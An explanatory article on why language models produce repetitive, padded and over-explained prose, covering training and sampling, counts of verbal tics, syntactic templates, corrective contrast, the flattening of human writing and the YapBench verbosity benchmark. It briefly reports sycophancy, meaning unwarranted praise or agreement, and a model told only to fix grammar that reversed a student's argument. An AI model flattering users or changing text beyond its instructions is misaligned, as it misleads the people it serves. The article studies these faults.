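# Why language models write repetitive, padded and over-explained prose, and how repeated cutting and style skills help

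## The three faults and how a language model comes to write

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that help with writing is the most common thing people want from language models.

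Language models' prose is nearly always grammatical and often accurate, but readers still complain about it. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and user discussion up to October 2026, starts from the observation that a correct answer can be tiresome to read. For the newest models, it reports both new complaints and praise for clearer prose, with very little measurement to compare the two.

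Most of the complaints are about three faults. The first is low prose variety. Prose variety is how much sentence length, structure and wording differ, both within one text and across all the texts a model produces. A paragraph that is acceptable on its own can still irritate readers who have seen many like it.

Padding is words that an editor can cut without losing anything the reader needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard for judging it, the "minimal sufficient answer", which is the shortest response that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, that answer is "Canberra", and repeating the question, adding a generic caveat or saying "Great question!" is padding. The standard suits questions like this one, but nobody can write down a single minimal version of an essay.

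Over-explanation is harder to spot because the content is true and sounds relevant, even though the reader does not need it. It includes restatements, obvious reasons and caveats that change nothing. It is a kind of padding, since an editor could cut it too, but identifying it requires knowing who the reader is. For example, a schoolchild may need a definition of inflation that would waste a central banker's time.

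### A specimen

The paragraph below is an invented example, and the library in it is fictional. Some of its mannerisms come from a list Wikipedia's editors keep of habits they associate with machine prose. Fast Company's *How to disguise your AI writing* (2025) reported several of these habits, including "not only … but also" constructions, groups of three and paragraphs that end by summing up.

> The town library will open on Sundays from the start of March. This is not just a timetable change, but a promise to readers. In an autumn survey, 412 of 600 members asked for Sunday hours. The new hours will be flexible, accessible and welcoming for the community. The new hours are a trial, and they will last six months. Staff need wages for Sunday shifts, so the trial will cost £9,000. Sunday opening may also make the reading room quieter on Saturday afternoons. The library will close on Mondays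 instead, so visitors should plan ahead. In other words, readers can visit on Sundays but not on Mondays. Overall, the change shows how a library can grow with its readers.

The paragraph has 120 words and makes six claims:

1. The library will open on Sundays from the start of March.
2. In an autumn survey, 412 of 600 members asked for Sunday hours.
3. The new hours are a six-month trial.
4. The trial will cost £9,000.
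5. Saturday afternoons may become quieter.
6. The library will close on Mondays.

| Where | Fault | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sentences have twelve words; seven open with their subject | Low prose variety | The rhythm gives no hint of which sentence matters |
| "not just a timetable change, but a promise to readers" | Padding, as a corrective contrast | Effort spent rejecting a view that nobody held |
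| "flexible, accessible and welcoming" | Padding, as a reflexive group of three | Three adjectives to take in, and no opening time |
| "Staff need wages for Sunday shifts" | Over-explanation: an obvious reason | A wait for the figure |
| "so visitors should plan ahead" | Over-explanation: advice the reader could supply | A few seconds, and a faint sense of being talked down to |
| "In other words …" | Over-explanation: a restated point | A search for some difference from the earlier sentences |
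| "Overall …" | Padding, as a closing summary | Attention held to the end for nothing new |

Corrective contrast, the second entry, is the pattern "not X but Y" or "It is not X. It is Y". Rhetoricians call it epanorthosis. Four of the ten sentences contain no new claim. These sentences and the two idle clauses take up 60 words, half of the paragraph.

The word "may" in the seventh sentence is needed, because without it a hope about Saturdays becomes a forecast. An editor cutting quickly could mistake it for filler. The order of the sentences is also a problem. People who usually come on a Monday need to know that the doors will be locked, but this comes only in the eighth sentence, after the adjectives.

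None of these devices is a fault in itself. A contrast is useful when somebody holds the view it rejects, and a forty-page argument may well need a summary. Wu and colleagues accordingly define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Counting can therefore show that a model uses a pattern often, but somebody has to read the passage to decide whether a given use serves a purpose.

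### Problems of a different kind

Every claim in the specimen could be true despite its style, just as a crisp, varied paragraph could be entirely false, so developers measure accuracy separately from style. OpenAI announced more focused answers and more reliable facts as two improvements, but gave a number only for the second. On financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also treats hallucination, the confident statement of invented facts, as a separate measure. The two kinds of problem may still be connected. Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work in which wordy answers were often less accurate and were associated with statistical signs of uncertainty in the model. This is a correlation, and trimming an uncertain answer would not make it accurate.

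Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is praise or agreement that the situation does not warrant. It overlaps with verbal tics when a model flatters with a stock phrase such as "Great question!" But a model can also flatter in fresh wording, or repeat itself while telling a user that they are wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that the two faults also require different evidence. Counting shows how often a model uses a phrase, but identifying sycophancy requires judging whether what the model endorsed deserved it.

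Verbatim looping is a malfunction in which a model produces the same string again and again. A related failure occurs when a model works with other software. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi diagnosed this in its MiMo model, which was sending identical requests to outside tools within one response. Such repeated requests are events in a program's log and have little to do with why the specimen is dull.

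### From prediction to an answer

Training starts with a very large amount of text. Developers adjust the model step by step so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Anthropic lists the training data for Claude Opus 5 as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, so a new model learns partly from text that other models generated. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of answering. If someone types in a question, the base model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

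Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) follows two openly documented model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, through the usual stages. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with suitable answers and learns the form of an answer. About a thousand pairs can be enough for the model to learn this.

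Next comes preference training, in which people or other models compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Anthropic, for example, engages crowd workers to do this. In the classic method, a second model, called the reward model, learns from those choices to score new answers, and the developers then adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which learns from the ranked answers without a reward model. Both families finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Anything the judges tend to favour, including length, can raise an answer's score, although Fortier and colleagues find that much of the sameness is in place before preference training begins.

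The company that runs a chatbot usually puts its own text, called a system prompt, at the start of the conversation to set rules and tone. The model's predictions depend on this text as well as on the user's question, so the same model can write differently in two products. Anthropic found that a model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, than without a system prompt.

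The model's output at each step is a list of probabilities, and a procedure called sampling picks a token from the list. Suppose the text so far ends with "flexible, accessible and", and the model gives "welcoming" 50%, "inclusive" 30%, "affordable" 15% and "quiet" 5% (invented figures). Two settings govern the draw:

- **Temperature** sharpens or flattens the odds. At 1.0 they stay as they are. At 0.5 each probability is in effect squared and the results rescaled to add up to one, which lifts "welcoming" to about 68%.
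- **Top-p** removes the unlikely tail. At 0.9 the program keeps the likeliest words until their shares reach at least 90%, so "quiet" drops out.

Randomness at this level changes the words more readily than the ideas. Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. Each model's answers to the same question still tended to read as paraphrases of each other.

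The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The visible answer therefore grows from left to right, and almost no current assistant goes back to change an earlier word. A person who discovers the main point in the eighth sentence can move it to the top, but a model can do this only if it drafts privately before answering or someone has it revise the answer.

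Many assistants now generate text, usually called reasoning or thinking, before the visible answer, and paying ChatGPT users can choose how much with a slider. Models write this text from left to right too, and may use all of it to work out the facts, so more reasoning does not guarantee an edited draft.

In another pass, a user or a program hands the finished text back and asks for a revision. Unless the software limits the model to marked passages, the model writes the whole text again from the first word, with the old version in view, so even a light edit can change the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example from a student's essay on self-driving cars. The student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model, told to fix only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps". It also wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh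 the benefits, which turned the student's reason into an argument against the conclusion.

### What the faults cost

Most obviously, unneeded sentences waste the reader's time. Borisov and colleagues add that they also mean more scrolling, more electricity and a higher bill, since companies that build on these models typically pay by the token. Output has also been growing. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, according to which average output on benchmark questions rises about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and about fivefold for models that reason first. Readers may not see all of that increase because, as Wu and colleagues warn, token totals can include private reasoning as well as the answer. Benchmark questions are also a poor guide to the length of a letter or a report.

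A worse problem is that readers can miss the main point. In August 2026 OpenAI published two models' answers to a San Francisco cyclist who wanted to know whether they could ride to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older model began well enough with "Probably yes", but then covered rain, wind, temperature, coastal mist, the drawbacks of a cotton shirt and a warning about surf. It put the one useful piece of advice, to bring a windbreaker, near the end. When the cyclist added a departure time, it repeated most of the forecast. The newer model mentioned the headwind early and kept to what a rider needs. OpenAI chose the example to promote the newer model, but even that model wrote three times that it would not rain and ended with an unrequested offer to watch the forecast.

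Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 5.5* similarly promises that the model "leads with what matters, avoids jargon". Anyone who sets out only to make answers shorter risks the opposite fault, prose so dense that it takes more effort to read than a longer version would. One user whom Wu and colleagues quote found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra denser and more effortful to read than earlier versions, though this is a single impression without sample texts.

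The last harm is to readers as a group. One library notice in the style of the specimen is only dull, but when very many people pass their drafts through a few models, the drafts begin to resemble each other. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tracked Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts month by month, and found that the spread in writing complexity narrowed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those trends alone are weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the narrowing, because the abstracts were already converging before that date, and in local news the amount of AI-written text did not predict the decline. The paper's rewriting experiments are stronger evidence. When models polished texts that people had written without AI, the variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50%, depending on the dataset and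 the model. The models used, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, have long been superseded, but Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar effect in newer, smaller models. Models from three companies all changed essays by 86 students in the same direction, while the students' own revisions went in many directions.

Ideas seem to converge less than style does. A meta-analysis of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, found a small but statistically significant loss of diversity in meaning across people who create with AI, which can occur even as each person's work becomes more creative. How far convergence goes may depend on how companies deploy the models. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which describes mathematically how writers adapt to a model, singles out two choices: whether everyone shares one model or has a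 personalised one, and whether the writers' text feeds back into the model's later behaviour. Convergence may also affect people who don't use chatbots. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the work by Sourati and colleagues, told Axios in *AI is changing how we write and speak* that they too begin to write like the models, because they get used to the predictable prose and come to hear it as influential writing.

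## Repeated words and sentence patterns

Readers can overestimate how often models use a pattern such as "not just X but Y", because people notice patterns they have learnt to dislike and overlook the pages without them. Researchers therefore count how often patterns occur. Some count single words and short phrases, some count the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence, and some count rhetorical constructions such as the corrective contrast. A model can improve at one of these levels and stay the same at another, for instance by using different words in the same sentence structure.

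### Rates and human baselines

Frequency is usually given as occurrences per 10,000 words, so twelve uses of "crucial" in 40,000 words make a rate of 3. This makes samples of different sizes comparable, but it misleads on short texts. The library notice quoted earlier has one corrective contrast in 120 words, which is a rate of 83, and cutting a single sentence would reduce it to zero.

A model's rate of using a word or sentence pattern means little without a human baseline, the rate at which people use it in the same genre. Dividing the model's rate by the human rate gives a ratio, and a ratio of 5 means the model uses the word or pattern five times as often as people do.

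The ratio between a model's use of a phrase and people's use of it can make rare phrases look more important than they are. Suppose people use a phrase once per million words and a model uses it 100 times (invented figures). The ratio is 100, but the phrase will appear in only about one in ten of the model's thousand-word articles. If the model uses a more common phrase 4,000 times per million words and people use it 2,000 times, the ratio is only 2, but the model's average article contains two extra uses. Predicting what readers will notice therefore requires the rate as well as the ratio.

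### Words and phrases

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the largest recent count, compared 10,000 articles by people with 90,000 by nine models, each of which wrote on the same 10,000 topics. Without matched topics, a model that wrote mostly about gardening would seem to overuse "soil". The count comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency that has a commercial interest in the subject but has publicly released its articles and results.

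Graphite counts a word, phrase or pattern as a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as people do and it also passes a minimum frequency. On that definition the nine models have nearly 13,000 tells between them, besides the em dash. About two thirds of these (65%) belong to one model family only:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra favours corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply". It uses phrases of this group 12 times as often as people.
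- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 favours superlatives such as "single most". It uses the frame "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people.
- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro favours formal transitions such as "furthermore". It uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often as people.

The total of 13,000 overstates the number of separate habits. Graphite counts single words as well as two- and three-word phrases, so overuse of "can help you" could also add "can help" and "help you" to the list.

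At the end of September, Graphite added Claude Opus 5.5, using 9,974 matched topics. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports 2,548 tells for the new model, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5 and 3,746 for the older Opus 4. Graphite also scores how differently two collections use words overall, with a lower score meaning a closer match. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 against the human articles, down from 0.064 for Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.109, slightly above the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.101.

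Every model received one fixed prompt, which did not ask it to avoid known tells or imitate a person. The results therefore reflect default habits, which a user's instructions might change. They also don't measure quality. Druck told Franzen that Graphite was not judging whether prose that reads more like a person's is better.

Whether a model seems to overuse em dashes can depend on the baseline. Opus 5 used about 29 per 10,000 words, which Druck describes as similar to the human rate in Graphite's articles. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, an analysis of 490,000 English web pages, found a rate of just under 6 in early 2023, so Opus 5 used about five times as many. Graphite's comparison is fairer for a model that is writing articles, since Pew's sample covers web pages in general.

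### Sentence length and grammar

Word counts miss rhythm. The simplest measure of rhythm is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the sentence lengths divided by their mean. Take two passages of four sentences each:

| Sentence lengths (words) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 19, 17, 18 | 18 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 5, 31, 12, 24 | 18 | 10.1 | 0.56 |

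Their average sentence length is the same, but anyone reading them aloud would hear a difference. The library notice scores zero because every sentence has twelve words. Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026) cites a University of Coruña study in which machine-generated sentences averaged 12 to 20 words and had a narrower range of lengths than people's.

The coefficient doesn't depend on the order of the sentences. Sentences of 5, 12, 24 and 31 words score the same as the second passage, although they get steadily longer while the passage alternates between short and long sentences. It is also easy to get a high score by adding a three-word fragment to every paragraph, but this soon becomes a repetitive pattern too.

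The best-known comparison of grammar in human and model writing is *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024). They gave six models, including GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, the first 500 words of texts by people and had the models write the next 500. They then compared the continuations with human writing on 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

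The most striking excess was in present participial clauses, the "-ing" phrases that add a second action to a sentence. Carnegie Mellon University's *is it human or is it ai* quotes a GPT-4o example that begins "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances". According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models with post-training used such clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often. Two of the models also used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

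Reinhart and colleagues also found constructions that models used less often than people did. GPT-4o used passives that name no doer ("the window was broken") about half as often. Many editors would consider that an improvement, so writing that differs from human writing isn't necessarily worse.

A program that had to identify a text's writer, either a person or one of the six models, was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The models in this study are now old, so its exact ratios no longer describe current products, but newer work still finds a shift in grammar. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, compared with essays people wrote without a model, essays written with one had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Models told to change as little as possible when editing existing essays still raised the use of adjectives by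 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. People revising their own essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

Model-written scientific prose shows some of the same elaboration. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models paraphrasing scientific texts used more negations and more adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "although" or "because", than the human originals. The originals had more conjunctions and more dates, partly because the models tended to drop references to earlier work.

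The shift towards nouns probably matters more to readers than the adjectives. "The board's implementation of a reduction in opening hours" and "The board cut opening hours" describe the same event, but in the longer version the reader has to work out the action from a noun. Fewer pronouns can also mean that the writer no longer appears in an essay meant to be about their own experience.

### Sentence templates

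Two phrases can share hardly any words and still sound alike. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". Both follow the order article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. A sequence of parts of speech that keeps recurring in a collection of texts is called a syntactic template.

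To find templates, a program labels every word with its part of speech. It then searches the labels for sequences of four to eight that recur, and keeps the 100 most common. Shaib and colleagues use three measures:

- **Template rate** is the share of texts that contain at least one template.
- **Templates per token** is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words, which allows for length.
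- **Compression ratio** is the size of the file of labels divided by its size after compression. Compression programs save space by storing a repeated sequence once, so repetitive grammar gives a higher ratio.

When OLMo-7B, a small open model, summarised film reviews, between 96% and 98% of its summaries contained at least one template of six labels, and there was roughly one template for every 25 words. Changing the temperature or top-p made almost no difference. When the model wrote freely with no task, fewer texts contained a template (71% to 77% with random sampling), and templates were several times less frequent. The model seems to use more templates when asked for a particular kind of text.

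People also use templates, but apparently less often. *Beyond Words*, Deep Paper's summary of the research, reports that 95% of film reviews by models contain at least one template, compared with 38% of those by people. A difference in length alone could produce this gap, because longer texts have more chances to contain a template. If models and people both produced one template per 50 words on average, scattered at random, about 39% of 25-word reviews and 95% of 150-word reviews would contain at least one. Templates per token is therefore a better measure for comparing writers.

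The result for temperature is more reliable because it compares a model with itself on the same task. It also means that a user who increases the randomness to get livelier prose may only get different adjectives in the same positions.

### Corrective contrast in different genres

A program can find "not X but Y" by its marker words, but how often people normally use the pattern depends heavily on the genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) therefore proposes an Epanorthosis Index, which is the number of corrective contrasts per 10,000 words in a model's text divided by the human rate in the same genre. An index of 1 means the model uses these contrasts as often as people do.

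Boggia, an Italian teacher with a degree in humanities computing, applied it to three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The models wrote short English texts from neutral prompts that did not mention the figure. The human texts included Wikipedia articles, answers from the question site Stack Exchange, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and speeches by Lincoln and Jefferson.

| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words | Index |
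|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstract | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

Only two of the gaps reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. In speeches, the models used the figure about twice as often as people (p = 0.03). Sonnet and Opus accounted for the excess, while Haiku stayed at the human rate. General wordiness does not explain the excess, because the models used fewer ordinary connectives than people in speeches. In informal answers, the models used the figure about a fifth as often as people (p = 0.05). Boggia's explanation is that people freely correct and qualify themselves when answering a peer's question, and the models do not.

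The evidence is limited because the samples are small. Boggia cut the texts into passages of a few hundred words, and the models' speeches came to 17 passages. If each passage had 200 to 400 words, the rate of 33.5 represents roughly 11 to 23 contrasts. The same calculation gives about one contrast across all the models' informal answers, so one or two more would have changed the index a great deal.

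Testing seven genres also makes a false positive more likely. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 30% of the time. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.007, and both results are well above that. Boggia acknowledges this and calls the findings suggestive.

Another weakness of the speech comparison is that the human speeches date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and modern ones might have a lower or higher rate. The program that finds the contrasts is also less reliable on human prose, at least in its Italian version, which often misclassified an ordinary "but" as a correction. If the English version does the same, the human rates are too high and the models' excess in speeches is larger than measured.

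Graphite's figure of 12 times the human rate does not necessarily contradict these results, because it is for a different company's model, writing web articles. Graphite also counted "rather than" as a corrective phrase, which Boggia's program does not. These differences are a reason to distrust any general statement that "AI" overuses the corrective contrast by a fixed factor. A user would do better to count it in the model and genre they are using.

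### Old tics fade and new ones appear

The em dash used to be the most famous sign of machine prose. Franzen reports that Opus 5.5 uses it 0.15 times per 10,000 words, compared with about 29 for its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra uses it 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. Druck also tracked 11 well-known tells across the three model families and found that their average strength had fallen by 21% to 50%. Astra uses familiar giveaways such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than people do.

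Meanwhile, the total number of tells barely changed. Astra has around 3,700, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models share only 45% of the tells found in either. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Claude Opus 5 uses "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. Druck suspects that developers test for the best-known habits and train them out, but told Franzen that this was a guess.

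Published writing shows a similar turnover. The academic-writing style skill *academic-de-llm* reports how often several features appeared in one journal's articles before and after chatbots became common. The figures below are rates per 10,000 words.

| Feature | 2019–21 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve", "showcase" and "underscore" | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| "crucial" | 1.6 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
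| "robust" | 4.2 | 9.9 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
| Superficial "-ing" clause | 1.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 6.6 |

A superficial "-ing" clause, such as ", highlighting the importance of careful tuning", adds a comment to a sentence but no fact. By 2026 "delve" and similar words had nearly vanished and "crucial" had dropped below its old level, but these clauses were still more than six times as common as before. One likely reason is that an author who has heard about "delve" can search for it and replace it in a minute, while these clauses are harder to spot, and removing one means rewriting the sentence.

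The strict search pattern gave about a ninefold increase in such clauses by 2024, while a broader pattern gave a 3.7-fold increase. The counts don't establish what caused the change. The journal's topics may have shifted over the five years. Its publisher also introduced screening for AI text during that period, so the later fall could be due to better models or stricter editors. When the author checked 26 supposed tells against ten collections of academic writing, only four held up across them, so applying any published list to a new field is risky.

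Writing patterns on the web change later than those of the newest models. In Pew Research Center's sample, em dashes were still becoming more common in early 2026, when they appeared about 11 times per 10,000 words, nearly twice the rate three years earlier. "Not X but Y" constructions rose from 0.9 to 2.7 per 10,000 words by late 2025, then fell to 2.4. The sample mixes pages written by people, by models and by both, so these rates describe what readers encounter but not who wrote it.

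### How rewriting brings texts closer together

A model's texts could match the human average on every count above and still be monotonous if they all sat close to that average. Sourati and colleagues measured the spread between texts and found that rewriting reduces the variance in complexity. Their study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 24 August 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026).

Their complexity score averages five features. Four measure vocabulary, for example by the share of different words or the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. Sentence length is not included. The researchers scored each text and then calculated the variance of the scores across all the texts. This variance measures differences between documents, so the result does not show that any single document became more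 monotonous.

The main experiment used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. Three models each rewrote every text twice, once when asked to rephrase it and once when asked for the best syntax and grammar. The variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, request and type of text. It fell most when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045.

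The two exceptions show that models don't always make texts more alike. Gemini's rephrasing of the stories reduced the variance by an amount small enough to be chance. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, although the same model made texts more alike on another task.

Rewriting also removed clues to who the writer was. The researchers trained programs to guess the age group of members of the US Congress from their speeches. On a standard accuracy measure, the programs scored 0.35 on the original speeches and 0.26 on the rewritten ones, compared with 0.24 for random guessing. Clues to gender, party and personality weakened too, but the programs still guessed those clearly better than chance. Some writers may like the anonymity, but readers of a personal essay or an application letter learn less about the person who wrote it.

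### The objection that all of this is ordinary English

People wrote every one of these patterns long before any model did. Boggia traces the corrective contrast to classical oratory and quotes Cicero on the conspirator Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The correction works there because the audience first hears something bad and then learns that the truth is worse. A model that never used this contrast would write arguments poorly. Mill's *On Liberty*, the source of the human rate for argument in Boggia's table, uses it 17 times per 10,000 words, well above the models' rate in most other genres.

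*academic-de-llm* also accepts the objection about words. It allows "crucial" in a sentence that establishes why something is crucial, and looks for problems in how densely such words occur and how often they occur together. The University of Western Australia article *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* similarly says that different people may use the same sentence structure, but not as often as machines do.

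A stronger form of the objection is that Graphite compares a single model with a large pool of human articles, presumably by many different writers, whose personal habits largely cancel out in the average. Almost any newspaper columnist would show hundreds of "tells" by that method. Recognisable habits are normal, and readers may even call a columnist's habits a voice.

A popular model supplies far more of what people read than any single writer does. A columnist's favourite phrase appears once a week in the column, but a phrase the model often uses can appear on the same morning in a letter from the bank, a school newsletter and an email from a colleague, even though none of the senders meant to sound like the others.

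Even so, lowering the model's rate to the human rate would solve only part of the problem. The human baseline includes plenty of bad writing, and a model could match that rate while putting every contrast in the wrong place.

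## Padding, over-explanation and over-dense answers

A model could use every word and sentence pattern as often as people do and still write three paragraphs where one would do. Counts per 10,000 words don't show this because they don't measure the length of the text.

### Where the extra words go

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" A sufficient answer is "Yes, but cool it quickly first, and reheat it until it is steaming hot." The table shows seven ways the answer could grow, with invented examples. Most of these ways appear under "excessive elaboration" or "stock framing" in Wu and colleagues' list of models' habits.

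| Part | Example | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "Freezing food is a great way to cut waste!" | Seldom, though a kind first line can soften bad news |
| Restated question | "You want to know whether cooked rice freezes well." | The question was ambiguous, and the user should check how the model took it |
| Background | "Rice is a staple food in much of the world." | The answer makes no sense without it |
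| Caveat | "The texture may vary with the type of rice." | It would change what the reader does |
| Headings and lists | The heading "Freezing rice" above two sentences | The reader will search a long answer or follow steps |
| Repeated conclusion | "So yes, you can freeze cooked rice." | The argument before it was long |
| Offer of more help | "Would you like some recipes for leftovers?" | The user may not know that the model can do the next step |

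Banning a whole row would be a mistake because it would also remove sentences that readers need. For example, the advice to cool the rice quickly is a caveat, but it has to stay because bacteria that survive cooking can multiply in warm rice.

Headings and lists add few words but change how an answer reads. A list usually leaves out words such as "because" and "unless", so readers have to work out how the points are connected.

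### One sentence, two readers

The preamble about waste is padding for every reader, but the line about texture is over-explanation only for some. It may be useful to someone serving the rice to guests, though a person with a tub of leftovers will not care about texture.

Borisov and colleagues print four models' answers to the question of which planet in the solar system is the largest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all added the planet's diameter in miles and kilometres and a comparison with Earth. Those facts could help a child making a poster, but not somebody doing a crossword. DeepSeek V3.2 also ended by calling Jupiter "the undisputed king of the planets", which would help neither reader.

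A chatbot's prompt often doesn't show whether the reader needs an explanation, so some over-explanation is reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a sentence takes four seconds to read, and that a reader who needs it would otherwise spend a minute looking the fact up. Including the sentence saves time on average if more than one reader in fifteen needs it. The threshold is lower when leaving the fact out could make someone ill.

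Most long answers take more time to read than they save. Suppose an answer contains ten explanatory sentences, each of which takes four seconds to read and saves a minute for the one reader in fifty who needs it. Everyone spends 40 seconds reading them to save an average of 12. The calculation changes if a user mentions being a chef or asks for one line, because the prompt then shows how much explanation that user needs.

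The question itself is also some evidence of how complex the answer should be. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and wanted complex ones only when the event was complex.

### How YapBench measures excess length

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, gets round the problem of the unknown reader by using only requests to which nearly everyone would want a short answer. "Yapping" is slang for talking too much. The benchmark has 304 English prompts in three categories:

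| Category | Prompts | Example | Shortest sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or empty input | 60 | "..." | "Could you clarify your question?" |
| Short factual question | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
| One-line coding task | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | "wc -l file.txt" |

The baseline for each prompt is the shortest sufficient answer. If the researchers kept disagreeing about that answer, they rewrote or dropped the prompt.

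They then sent each prompt to the models with no system prompt or earlier conversation. The YapScore is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline, in characters, with a minimum of zero. Hidden reasoning and the symbols that produce headings and bold type do not count. If the baseline is "George Orwell" (13 characters), a model that answers "George Orwell wrote the novel 1984, which came out in 1949." (59 characters) scores 46.

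For each category, the researchers take the model's median score, so that a few enormous answers do not dominate the result. The YapIndex is the plain average of the three medians. These are the figures for four of the ten models with the lowest indexes:

| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
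| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest index of all 76 models, despite being among the oldest. The others in the table each have a different weakness. Grok 4 Fast wrote almost nothing beyond the required line of code but added a couple of sentences to a typical factual answer, and GPT-4.1 mini did the reverse. GPT-5 had the lowest excess on factual questions, 8.5 characters, but was not in the overall top ten. Small differences in rank mean little because the margins of error overlap for every model from fourth to tenth place.

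Newer models were slightly wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. If there were no trend at all, a correlation at least that strong would still turn up about 12% of the time. The success of GPT-3.5 Turbo is better evidence that a capable model need not be wordy and that wordiness depends partly on choices in training. Borisov and colleagues suspect that post-training contributes to it.

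Newer models have since replaced those in the test, so the ranking is no guide to current products. The test also does not check whether answers are correct, so a blank reply would get a perfect score of zero. The researchers assumed that any modern assistant would get such easy prompts right.

The baselines for unclear input are also open to dispute. GPT-5.2 exceeds them by 190 characters, or about thirty words. If someone types only "help", thirty words that suggest a few possibilities may be more useful than "What do you need help with?" The researchers plan to add a control set of tasks that need detail, so that the benchmark does not reward answers that are too short.

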